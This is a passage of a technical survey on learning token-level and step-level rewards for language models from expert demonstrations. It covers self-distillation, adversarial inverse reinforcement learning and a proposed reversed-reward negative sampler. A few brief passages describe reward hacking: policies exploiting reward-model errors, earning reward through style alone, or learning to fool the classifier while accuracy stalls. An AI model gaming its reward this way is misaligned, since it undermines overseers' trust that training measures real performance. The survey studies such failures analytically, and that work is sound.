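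GSIL and SPIN are other methods that learn from demonstrations, by comparing them with the model's own outputs. Dense-Path REINFORCE also had the highest win rates, between 57% and 67%, on two easier sets of prompts. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than fine-tuning. All of these tests measure how well a model follows instructions, not whether its reasoning steps are valid.

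Token rewards may work better than giving the reward at the last token without identifying the right tokens. In plain REINFORCE, both versions have the same expected update, because the rewards before a token don't depend on the choice of that token. Leaving out those earlier rewards only makes the updates less noisy, though that can matter a lot in practice, as the results for Mistral suggest.

Li, Vu and colleagues give one example, a problem about overtime pay in which someone earns 10 dollars an hour and 1.2 times as much for the last 5 hours. They changed the multiplier in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2. The reward fell at the altered digit and changed little at most other tokens.

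The two rows of log-probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the theory. According to the shaping argument, including the value terms shouldn't change the average update, but including them raised the win rate by 8 to 13 points. This might be noise, or the value at the end of the text might not be the zero that the argument requires.

### Whether the reward can improve on the imitator

If we use $\beta \log \pi$ as the reward and add an entropy bonus with the same weight $\beta$, the best policy is the imitator $\pi$ itself, so reinforcement learning gains nothing. Without the bonus, the best policy always writes the output that is most probable under $\pi$.

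Using an imitator's own log-probabilities as the reward can improve it when its mistakes are scattered, but does harm when it keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the imitator solves a problem correctly 60% of the time, always in the same words, and makes various mistakes otherwise. Training on this reward would raise its accuracy to 100%. But if it writes one particular wrong solution 50% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time, the same training would make it always wrong.

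Hao and colleagues use a slightly different reward, the token's logit minus the highest logit at the next step. The policy that maximises this reward always picks the imitator's most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. A perfectly optimised policy would therefore be no better than the imitator with greedy decoding.

In practice, they did improve on the imitation-trained model. They fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model, on 60,000 dialogue pairs, then trained it with this reward on a million film-subtitle prompts without responses. Its score on BLEU-2, which measures word overlap with a reference response, rose from 8.96 to 11.02. Fine-tuning it instead on its own responses to these prompts gave 9.10. *Beyond Imitation* used no new prompts, so the two tests are different.

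Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim, in *Generalist Reward Models*. They take a reward, which they call the endogenous reward, from the logits of any model trained on next-token prediction, without further training. Let $H$ be the length of the output and $\varepsilon$ the imitator's largest error in the log-probability of any token. They prove that the imitator falls short of the expert by at most a constant times $H^2\varepsilon$, and a policy trained on the endogenous reward by at most a constant times $H\varepsilon$.

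The theorem compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't show that the trained policy is better. It also leaves out the entropy bonus, although the proof assumes that the expert was maximising reward plus bonus. With the bonus included, the imitator's shortfall is $\beta$ times its divergence from the expert. This shortfall is at most $\beta H\varepsilon$, so it is also linear in length.

In their experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward raised its average accuracy on five sets of maths problems from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the one example they give, the original model fails to solve the problem and starts writing Python code with invented output, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. They don't compare the trained model with greedy decoding from the original model, so the gain may come largely from less random outputs. They also show that repeating the procedure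 with the new model's reward gains nothing, because the new model is already optimal for that reward.

### Length and common phrasing

A log-probability reward also depends on how many ways an answer can be worded. Suppose 10% of demonstrations answer the pencil question with just "12 euros", while 90% explain the calculation, in a thousand equally common wordings. The short answer has a log-probability of −2.3 and each explanation has one of −7.0. The policy that maximises this reward gives only the short answer, although the demonstrators preferred to explain nine times out of ten.

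This problem affects both length and style, because longer texts usually allow more variations and stock phrases have fewer alternatives. It probably explains much of the poor result in the table for log-probabilities alone, which left all four models worse than before training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes another remedy, a length penalty that a method called DICE adds to its implicit reward.

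*Generalist Reward Models* acknowledges that frequent responses receive higher rewards. Its implementation departs from the theory by giving later tokens less weight. In the maths experiment, each token counts 5% less than the one before, so the first 50 tokens carry about 92% of the weight in a long solution. With this discounting, the arbitrary values no longer cancel, and errors late in the solution barely affect the score. *Beyond Imitation* tested similar discounts and got its best results without discounting.

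The endogenous reward nevertheless did well at choosing the better of two responses on the RM-Bench benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models. Its accuracy was 84.7% on chat and 91.2% on safety, but only 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen's developers had also trained this model on preferences, so its probabilities don't come from imitation training alone.

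Another weakness appears when the policy learns from its own samples. In Hao and colleagues' dialogue experiment, training became unstable when the latest version of the policy generated the samples, and the policy began to write meaningless sentences. The demonstrations contain no such sentences, so the imitator has had little chance to learn that they are bad. Hao and colleagues solved the instability by updating the model that generates the samples only once every 5,000 steps.

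### Comparing a model with itself after it has seen the demonstration

An imitator's reward would be more useful if it came from a better policy than the one being trained. In *Inverse-Q*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2024) estimate such a policy from the model's own responses, without preference data, and use the estimate to reward tokens. They report that this method matches or exceeds reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

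Their supporting lemma states that a model improves by moving part of the way towards a better policy. As printed, the formula for the mixture subtracts the better policy instead of adding it, so the mixture's probabilities don't sum to 1. The lemma is true with the sign corrected, but it assumes that the better policy is available.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, obtain a better policy by putting the demonstration in the prompt. A "student" answers the question $x$ without help. A "teacher", which is the same model with the demonstration $c$ added to its prompt, scores each token that the student writes:

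$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the student gives "6" a probability of 0.25 in the pencil problem and the teacher gives it 0.02, writing "6" gets a reward of −2.5. If the student gives "8" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.95, writing "8" gets 0.46. How common a phrase is has little effect on its reward, because both models give stock phrases a high probability. The student also gets feedback on its own mistakes, at points that no demonstration passes through. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) adds that every token gets a reward even if all the sampled answers are wrong, when the student would learn nothing from training on final answers.

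The derivation follows DPO's, with the current policy as the reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model behaves like the best policy when its prompt contains the demonstration.

They tested this assumption with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that requires calling a software tool correctly. The model succeeded 42% of the time without demonstrations and 100% of the time with them. The high success rate is unsurprising, since each demonstration shows how to answer the question being asked. They also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them, which is more persuasive. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model did, with a divergence of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26.

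They report higher accuracy on new tasks and less forgetting of old ones than with fine-tuning. But these results aren't a clean test of the token reward, because the derivation requires minimising the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's tokens, and they found that the forward version, which averages over the teacher's, worked better.

The reward also measures closeness to what the teacher would write, not validity. A demonstration that uses digits might lower the teacher's probability for "eight" from 0.10 to 0.01, giving the word a reward of −2.3, nearly as low as the reward for the actual mistake. *iSDFT* (2026) raises the related objection that the method treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution rather than as a direction for improvement.

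The log-ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the demonstration, the quantity named in the title of *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026). So if the model's probabilities are consistent, it also measures how much the token raises the probability of the demonstration. A similar method, CPMI by Lee and colleagues, worked only when it included wrong answers, which is a reason to be cautious about scores that depend on a good example alone.

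Some later methods add outcome labels for this reason or to get a more reliable signal. RLSD, a method described in *H²SD* (2026), raises the probabilities of an output's tokens if the final answer is right and lowers them if it is wrong. The teacher affects only the size of each change. If a solution fails, RLSD lowers the probability of "6" more than that of "8", within fixed limits. But if a solution succeeds, the teacher can't turn the reward for a wrong step into a penalty.

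## The view that rewards must be learned by contrast with the model's own output

The probabilities of a model trained to imitate experts are least reliable on text that no expert would write, and a policy in training often generates such text. Most inverse reinforcement learning for language models therefore uses samples of the policy's own output alongside the demonstrations. A reward model learns to score expert text above the policy's text, the policy trains on that reward by reinforcement learning, and the two steps repeat with fresh samples. Researchers call this adversarial because the policy learns to generate text that the reward model can't distinguish from expert text. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced this form of imitation for control tasks in 2016.

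### Expert average minus policy average

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the reward update from maximum likelihood. Let $r_\phi(x,y)$ be the reward of output $y$ for prompt $x$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Suppose that experts write as the best policy for this reward would, under a penalty of weight $\beta$ for straying from the reference model:

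$$p_\phi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)}, \qquad Z_\phi(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The log-likelihood of a demonstration is then $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r_\phi/\beta - \log Z_\phi$. The reference term doesn't depend on $\phi$, and the gradient of $\log Z_\phi$ is

$$\frac{1}{Z_\phi} \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y')/\beta}\, \frac{\nabla r_\phi(x,y')}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_\phi}\!\left[\nabla r_\phi(x,y')\right].$$

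So the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla r_\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\phi}[\nabla r_\phi]\right).$$

There are too many possible outputs to sum over to compute $Z_\phi$. But $p_\phi$ is the target of reinforcement learning on $r_\phi$, so we can train a policy on the current reward and average over its samples.

The minus sign comes from $Z_\phi$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, not from anyone labeling those samples as bad. This is the same contrast as in fine-tuning, but between whole outputs instead of tokens. Suppose the reward model stores a separate number for each solution to the pencil problem, and $\beta = 1$. The gradient for each number is then the solution's frequency among experts minus its frequency in the policy's output. The frequencies here are invented.

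| Solution | Expert | Policy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with "8 euros" | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Correct, with "eight euros" | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, with "6 euros" | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The solution with "eight euros" is correct, but it loses reward because the policy writes it more often than the experts do. A negative sample is therefore an output the policy overuses, not necessarily a bad one. The update stops when the policy and the experts produce outputs at the same frequencies.

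The derivation concerns only the reward of the whole output. If that reward is a sum over tokens, the derivation leaves its split among the tokens as undetermined as imitation training does. A method for scoring steps therefore needs a further assumption or training signal.

### Scoring an agent's actions

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, takes a single turn of an agent as the unit, consisting of some reasoning and a command. His method, InversePRM, trains a PRM $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward for one turn is the part of that total which doesn't come from later turns,

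$$\Delta = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action that the current policy samples there. A classifier treats $\sigma(\Delta)$ as the probability that the turn came from an expert. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ for expert turns and $-\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ for turns from the current policy and all earlier ones. The policy then trains on $Q$ itself, so an action can earn a high score for what it makes possible later. This is closer to a prefix value than to validity, with resemblance to the expert taking the place of success.

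Choudhury tested InversePRM on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. An 8-billion-parameter expert model, which solved 91.0% of the test games, supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The policy had 3 billion parameters and initially solved 64.9%. One round of InversePRM raised this to 82.8% and a second to 86.6%, whereas fine-tuning on the same demonstrations gave 63.4%. Choudhury's explanation is that a fine-tuned policy struggles to recover once it leaves the expert's path, while InversePRM lets the policy practise in the game.

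For comparison, a PRM trained on outcome rewards from 70,000 rollouts led to 73.9% after one round and 85.8% after two. The demonstrations clearly sped up early progress, but the final difference is only about one of the 134 test games. InversePRM trains without outcome labels, which makes it the purest example here of a step-level method that learns from demonstrations alone, but the evidence for it comes from one game environment and one expert.

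### Scoring every token of a worked solution

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier on written reasoning. For each token, it returns a probability $D_t$ that the text so far belongs to a good solution, and the token's reward is $\log D_t - \log(1-D_t)$. A mask selects the tokens that count in training, either all of them (dense), every fifteenth (interval) or only the last (sparse). Tokens outside the mask take the reward of the next token inside it.

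The positive examples are expert solutions and policy solutions whose final answer matches the expert's. The negative examples are corrupted expert solutions and policy solutions with a different final answer. For GSM8K, the researchers corrupt a solution by flipping an arithmetic sign, changing a number, or swapping the final answer with an earlier figure. For the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and MedReason (medicine), ChatGPT-5.2 writes a plausible argument for each wrong option.

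If the expert's answer is right, the answer match is equivalent to the label "final answer correct". The method therefore relies on sequence-level supervision as well as demonstrations, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the match as weak supervision that needs no verifier. In the dense version, every token gets the label of its whole solution, as in the ORM of Uesato and colleagues, so the classifier learns something like a prefix value.

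The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that three models solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| Learned reward, sparse | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| Learned reward, interval | 78.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
| Learned reward, dense | 38.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| Reward for correct final answers | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

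Across all three datasets, the sparse version beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, and a plain reward for correct answers beat every learned reward in all nine. The sparse version is in effect an ORM, since it learns to score only the finished solution. The researchers attribute the poor dense results to the classifier's errors, which add up when every token contributes one.

I don't think these results count against step-level credit, because the policy never received any. Before each policy update, the method averages the token rewards over the solution and applies that average to every token, so the token rewards served only as a noisier score for the whole solution.

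The token scores helped to locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K solutions, altered one number or operator in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best dense model, the drop came within one token of the change 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The abstract's figure of 86.1% comes from the interval version, where chance is 56%. Both figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the classifier had trained on the same kinds of alteration.

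They also used the mean reward to choose among 16 solutions, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases. The policy that dense training had reduced to 38.4% gained the most, 17.4 points, while the sparse version of the same model gained 3.0 points.

### Correcting for an imperfect policy

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the gradient derived above. That gradient requires samples from the best policy for the current reward, but in practice the policy is not fully optimised for that reward. *rePIRL* corrects for this by weighting each sample $y$ by $e^{r(y)}/\pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is its probability under the actual policy, and dividing by the sum of the weights. High-reward outputs that the policy rarely generates therefore count for more.

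Such weights can become very uneven on long texts. If two failed solutions have equal rewards and log-probabilities of −100 and −110, the less likely one gets about 22,000 times the weight and almost entirely determines the update. Wu and colleagues nevertheless report better results with the weights than with the simpler remedy of updating the policy more often.

The experiments used 7,000 maths problems and 7,000 coding problems, each with four demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to train two small Qwen models. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. PRIME, one of the baselines, keeps retraining an implicit PRM on outcome labels while the policy learns.

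| Method | 3B, maths | 3B, code | 4B, maths | 4B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

rePIRL has the highest average in every column. Its lead over the outcome reward on maths with the 3B model is 1.8 points, though the text of the paper gives 2.8. More than three quarters of that lead comes from AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, where rePIRL solved 10.0% and the outcome reward 3.3%. That is a difference of two problems, and the untrained model also solved 10.0%. The gains with the 4B model are larger and more evenly spread.

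rePIRL uses outcome labels in three places, although the paper presents it as learning from expert trajectories alone. Wu and colleagues drop problems on which accuracy is above 80% or below 20%. They add the policy's correct solutions to the expert data, so only its failed solutions serve as negatives. They also train the policy on the outcome reward plus the PRM's score multiplied by 0.05 or 0.1.

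Two of their tests show how much these labels matter. In the first, the expert data left out the policy's correct solutions, and the 3B model's maths average fell to 31.7, the same as with the outcome reward alone (though AIME again accounts for most of the drop). In the second, the policy trained on the PRM's score without the outcome reward and gained 13.6 points on MATH-500, compared with 16.4 for the full method and 17.6 for the outcome reward alone. So the PRM carries a good deal of information about correctness. But the researchers describe removing the outcome reward only from the policy's training, so the PRM was presumably still trained on solutions sorted by outcome.

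### Judging only the answer

Other researchers use the same loop to learn a reward for the complete answer rather than for each step. Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar did so in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to alignment from demonstrations. According to Cai and colleagues, the paper showed that a classifier trained this way works as a reward model for best-of-N, but didn't explore stable joint training or tasks that need much reasoning. Wu and colleagues say that alignment work focuses on whole answers because it mainly aims to optimise complete responses, which amounts to treating each response as a single action.

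Cai and colleagues' reason is that expert answers are plentiful, for instance on question-and-answer websites, but seldom come with the reasoning that produced them. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so fine-tuning a reasoning model on answers alone would require summing over all of them. A reward that depends only on the question and the answer avoids this sum and lets the policy learn its own reasoning.

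RARO uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and gives an answer. The critic reasons about that answer and an expert's, then labels one as the expert's or the pair as a tie. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with a checker. On DeepMath, a set of general maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative without a checker and 66.2% with one. Poetry has no checker, so GPT-5 compared the models' poems with the experts'. It chose RARO's poems over the experts' 25.0% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's 5.9% of the time.

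*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) also starts from answers without reasoning. In its method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), a separate judge model reads one answer at a time and gives the probability that it is a reference answer. This probability is the policy's reward. The judge never receives the policy's reasoning, since it could then recognise the policy's answers just by the presence of reasoning. The researchers also exclude badly formatted outputs from the judge's training, because reasoning might leak into the answer.

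Bou and colleagues tested RAL on multiplying four-digit numbers, a coding version of Countdown, and deriving chemical formulas from a text notation for molecules. With capable judges and enough training, it matched reinforcement learning with a checker. In the coding task, a 32-billion-parameter judge led to better results than the checker after 4,000 steps, though they trained RAL for longer than the baselines. They also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals from the title. Scientists found these harder to tell from real abstracts than abstracts written by leading general-purpose models. This test measured only resemblance to real abstracts, so it doesn't show that the proposals would be good.

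None of these answer-level methods yields a PRM, so wrong steps that lead to an expert-like answer go unpunished.

### When the classifier learns style

If the experts write in short plain lines and the policy writes numbered lists, a classifier can separate them perfectly without using the mathematical content. The policy then earns reward by dropping the lists.

Fanconi and colleagues measured this with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. When the classifier learned to separate expert solutions from policy solutions regardless of their answers, the trained policy solved 31% of the problems. Treating policy solutions with matching answers as positive examples raised this to 56%, because the positive and negative examples then both included text in the policy's style. It also raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding corrupted expert solutions as negative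 examples, so that both sets also included the expert's style, raised the correlation to 0.54 and made the reward less dependent on format. The corrupted solutions barely changed the policy's accuracy, but the gain from using the reward to choose among its solutions grew from 8 to as much as 18 points.

Bou and colleagues argue that the problem can go away during training. Once the policy has copied the experts' formatting and vocabulary, those features no longer help the judge tell expert text from the policy's, so it must find deeper differences. They cite as evidence that larger judges and longer training both gave better results. However, the answers in their tests with a checker were numbers, expressions and formulas, which leave little room for style.

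The 31% result shows that this process is unreliable in a short run with a small classifier. Fanconi and colleagues trained for 400 steps after a warm-up, a tenth of what Bou and colleagues needed in their coding task, so the classifier might have stopped relying on formatting in a longer run. It's also unclear how a judge would stop using style if the policy can't fully imitate it, as may happen with a distinctive human author.

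### When good outputs become negatives

The better the policy gets, the more of its outputs are as good as the expert's, and a classifier that sorts text by its source still labels them all negative. If $p_E$ is the experts' distribution and $\pi$ the policy's, and the classifier sees equal amounts of both, its best possible prediction is

$$D(y) = \frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y) + \pi(y)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log\frac{D(y)}{1 - D(y)} = \log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

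In the example above, the correct solution with "eight euros" gets $\log(0.20/0.30) = -0.41$. If the policy matches the experts exactly, every output gets 0, including the rare wrong ones. A classifier that is updated along with the policy until the policy matches the experts is therefore useless as a reward model afterwards.

Wu and colleagues' formulation avoids this in theory. It is equivalent to a classifier of the form $D = \tilde p/(\tilde p + \pi)$, where $\tilde p$ is proportional to $e^{r}$. Because the formula already includes the policy's probability, the reward only has to model the experts' probability, and it converges to $\log p_E$ plus a constant. Choudhury's use of samples from all earlier policies also helps, because the PRM must still score the experts above those weaker policies.

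Labelling the policy's good outputs as positive removes the problem more directly. Fanconi and colleagues label an output positive when its answer matches the expert's, and Wu and colleagues do so when its answer is correct, but both methods then need answers that a program can compare. Negatives can also come from a source other than the policy, such as a reward model with its sign flipped.

Cai and colleagues' remedy does not require checking whether answers are correct. In their first version, the critic judged one answer at a time, and its judgments became nearly random as the policy improved. Their final version shows the critic the expert's answer and the policy's answer together and allows a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and, say, 0.55 for a tie, so a tie gives it a higher expected reward whenever its chance of identifying the expert's answer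 is below 55%. When the critic declares a tie, the policy gets a fixed reward instead of a nearly random one. On DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without ties and 36.9% without the comparison. Each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the effect of ties alone is uncertain.

### Keeping the two models in balance

Joint training can also fail because one model learns faster than the other. If the reward model learns too slowly, the policy exploits its errors, so Fanconi and colleagues update the reward model three times for each policy update. If the reward model learns too fast, it scores all the policy's outputs near zero, and the scores don't distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Bou and colleagues guard against this by skipping the judge's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold.

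The reward model can also stop penalizing mistakes that the policy no longer makes, which allows the policy to return to them. The usual protection is a replay buffer, a store of earlier outputs that the reward model continues to train on. Removing it from RARO lowered accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of plain fine-tuning (35.7%). Bou and colleagues used a buffer in their grant experiment and also smoothed the reward by changing the judge's weights gradually. Limiting the size of the rewards seems to matter less. In Fanconi and colleagues' tests, accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% with various limits and was 58% with none.

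A rising reward does not prove that training is working. In some of Fanconi and colleagues' runs, mostly those with denser rewards, the learned reward rose while accuracy on held-out questions did not. A fall in the reward model's own accuracy to 50% is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the policy has become as good as the experts or that it has learned to fool the reward model. All five groups that trained a policy jointly with its reward model used performance on held-out tasks to choose which version to keep or which result to report. In maths and code, this means checking final answers, so even the methods that train without outcome labels used some to decide when to stop.

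## The proposal to sample negative tokens from a reversed reward model

A reward model that learns from demonstrations needs negative samples, and the policy's own outputs become less suitable as the policy improves. Another option is to sample negatives from a reversed reward model, which is the same reward model with its sign flipped, so that sampling favours tokens the original scores low. A search found no published test of this exact method, so the rest of this section constructs it from known parts.

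The recipe starts with a set of demonstrations and a token reward, such as the log-ratio of a fine-tuned model and its reference model.

1. At each position of a demonstration, keep the text so far and flip the sign of the reward for every possible next token.
2. Sample a token that the flipped reward favours.
3. Train the reward model to score this token below the demonstrated one.
4. Repeat with the updated reward model.

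Suppose a demonstration for the pencil problem continues "4 packs cost 4 × 2 =" with "8". Ideally, the sampler picks "6" as the negative token, and the reward model learns that "6" is worse than "8" at this point. Every position provides such a comparison, but the method, like fine-tuning, never trains on text that follows a mistake.

### Deriving the sampler

Let $r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$ be the reward for token $a$ after the text $s$. The sampler starts from the reference model and shifts probability towards tokens with low rewards:

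$$\pi_{\text{neg}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{-\lambda r(s,a)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{1+\lambda}\, \pi(a \mid s)^{-\lambda}.$$

Substituting the definition of $r$ gives the right-hand side, and dividing by the sum over all tokens turns it into probabilities. $\lambda$ controls the strength of the reversal. The sampler is the reference model at $\lambda = 0$, the trained model $\pi$ at $\lambda = -1$, and the fully reversed model, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2/\pi$, at $\lambda = 1$.

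Suppose there are three possible tokens, A, B and C, and A is the demonstrated one. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For $\lambda = 1$, the values of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2/\pi$ are 0.357, 0.45 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 1.207, gives the reversed sampler's probabilities, 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33. It therefore picks the demonstrated token 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the trained model.

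Suppose the reward model trains with $\beta = 1$ and the logistic loss $-\log \sigma(r(a^+)) - \log(1 - \sigma(r(a^-)))$, where $a^+$ is the demonstrated token and $a^-$ is the sampled one. The loss lowers the negative's score with weight $\sigma(r(a^-))$, which is 0.58 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.33 for C. The last column below averages these weights over the sampling distribution.

| $\lambda$ | A (demonstrated) | B | C | Mean training weight |
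|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (trained model) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0 (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 1 (reversed model) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

### Clean negatives and informative negatives

A false negative is a good token that the sampler picks as a negative. Raising $\lambda$ makes the sampler pick the most obvious one, the demonstrated token, less often. It also makes the negatives less informative, because the sampler increasingly picks tokens that the reward model already rejects, which lowers the training weight.

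A simpler way to avoid the demonstrated token is to discard it whenever it is sampled. The mean weight on the remaining negatives is then 0.38 for the trained model and 0.37 for the reversed one, so nearly all of the drop from 0.52 to 0.43 comes from sampling A less often. The reversal also shifts samples from B to C, the token with the lower reward, which helps only if C is actually worse.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that negative steps taken from other problems are often too easy to reject, and that artificially altered steps can contain traces that a model learns to recognise. Its own method uses a later step of the same solution as the negative, which is harder to reject. For example, after "12 pencils make 4 packs", the step "The change is 20 − 8 = 12 euros" would count as wrong because it comes too early, even though the statement is true.

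The best evidence on this trade-off comes from whole solutions rather than tokens. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. They reversed the reward for the answer but kept a positive reward for solutions that a reward model rated highly. A reversed reward model would instead favor solutions with low ratings.

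They then trained three models with DPO, using correct solutions as the preferred examples and the convincing wrong ones as the rejected. All three had already been through reinforcement learning, and their average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points. (The printed averages divide the sum of the seven scores by eight, so these figures are recalculated from the individual results.) Using ordinary wrong solutions as the rejected examples instead lowered all three averages, by 0.6 to 4.4 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that convincing wrong solutions make better negatives than ordinary ones.

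False negatives lowered accuracy more than easy negatives did. The full method raised the average score of a model that had not been through reinforcement learning from 33.3% to 34.5% on five maths benchmarks. Dropping the requirement that negatives have wrong answers reduced the average to 27.0%. Dropping the requirement that they be well formatted, which let the generator produce degenerate text, reduced it to 31.5%. Di and colleagues avoided false negatives by checking final answers, which a method that uses only demonstrations cannot do.

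### What happens over many rounds

We can work out what repeating the recipe would do if training were perfect. Let $p_E$ be the experts' probability for a token in a given context and $r_k$ the reward after round $k$. The best classifier scores a token by $\log(p_E/\pi_{\text{neg}})$, for the same reason as with policy samples. With $\beta = 1$, inserting the sampler gives

$$r_{k+1} = \log\frac{p_E}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \lambda\, r_k + c_k,$$

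where $c_k$ is the same for every token in that context.

At $\lambda = 0$, the reward is $\log(p_E/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ up to a constant. A perfectly fine-tuned model has $\pi = p_E$, so its log-ratio to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already gives this reward. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the rewards converge to the same quantity times $1/(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$ they grow linearly, because every round adds the quantity again, and above 1 they grow exponentially.

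With perfect training, the recipe either ranks tokens exactly as the fine-tuned model's log-ratio does or never converges. This is expected, because the recipe computes its negatives from two models it already has, which adds no new information about which tokens are bad. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model for image descriptions without labels, and its only supervision comes from the choice of negatives. Those negatives are descriptions deliberately edited to be wrong, so they do add outside knowledge. Any benefit of the reversed sampler would have to come from imperfect training, for instance if a network learns faster from some comparisons than from others.

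The growth at $\lambda = 1$ turns a mild preference for one token into a near-ban on the other. Suppose experts write "8" 80% of the time and "eight" 20% of the time, while the reference model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. If all rewards start at zero, a policy that multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r}$ will favor "8" by 4 to 1 after the first round, matching the experts. After ten rounds the odds will be more than 10,000 to 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$ they settle at 9.6 to 1, still higher than the experts' odds.

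Errors in the initial reward also carry over, multiplied by the reversal strength $\lambda$ every round, so early mistakes can persist or grow when $\lambda$ is 1 or more. After five rounds, about 3% of an initial error remains at $\lambda = 0.5$ and all of it remains at $\lambda = 1$, while at $\lambda = 2$ the error is 32 times as large.

### Acceptable words as negatives

These calculations assume that the demonstrations contain every context many times. In practice most contexts occur only once, so the score of an acceptable alternative to the demonstrated token depends largely on how often the sampler picks it as a negative.

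Suppose numbers are written as digits in all the demonstrations, and the model learns this habit faster than it learns arithmetic. After "4 packs cost 4 × 2 =", the next-token probabilities might change as follows. The figures are invented, and the last row counts all other tokens as a single token.

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Reversed sampler, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (demonstrated) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
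| 6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| eight | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The reversed sampler picks "eight" more often than the actual mistake, "6", because the model has moved furthest away from "eight". The logistic loss partly offsets this by giving "eight" a lower weight. Even so, the average push against "6" is less than twice the push against "eight", compared with 17 times if the samples came from the trained model.

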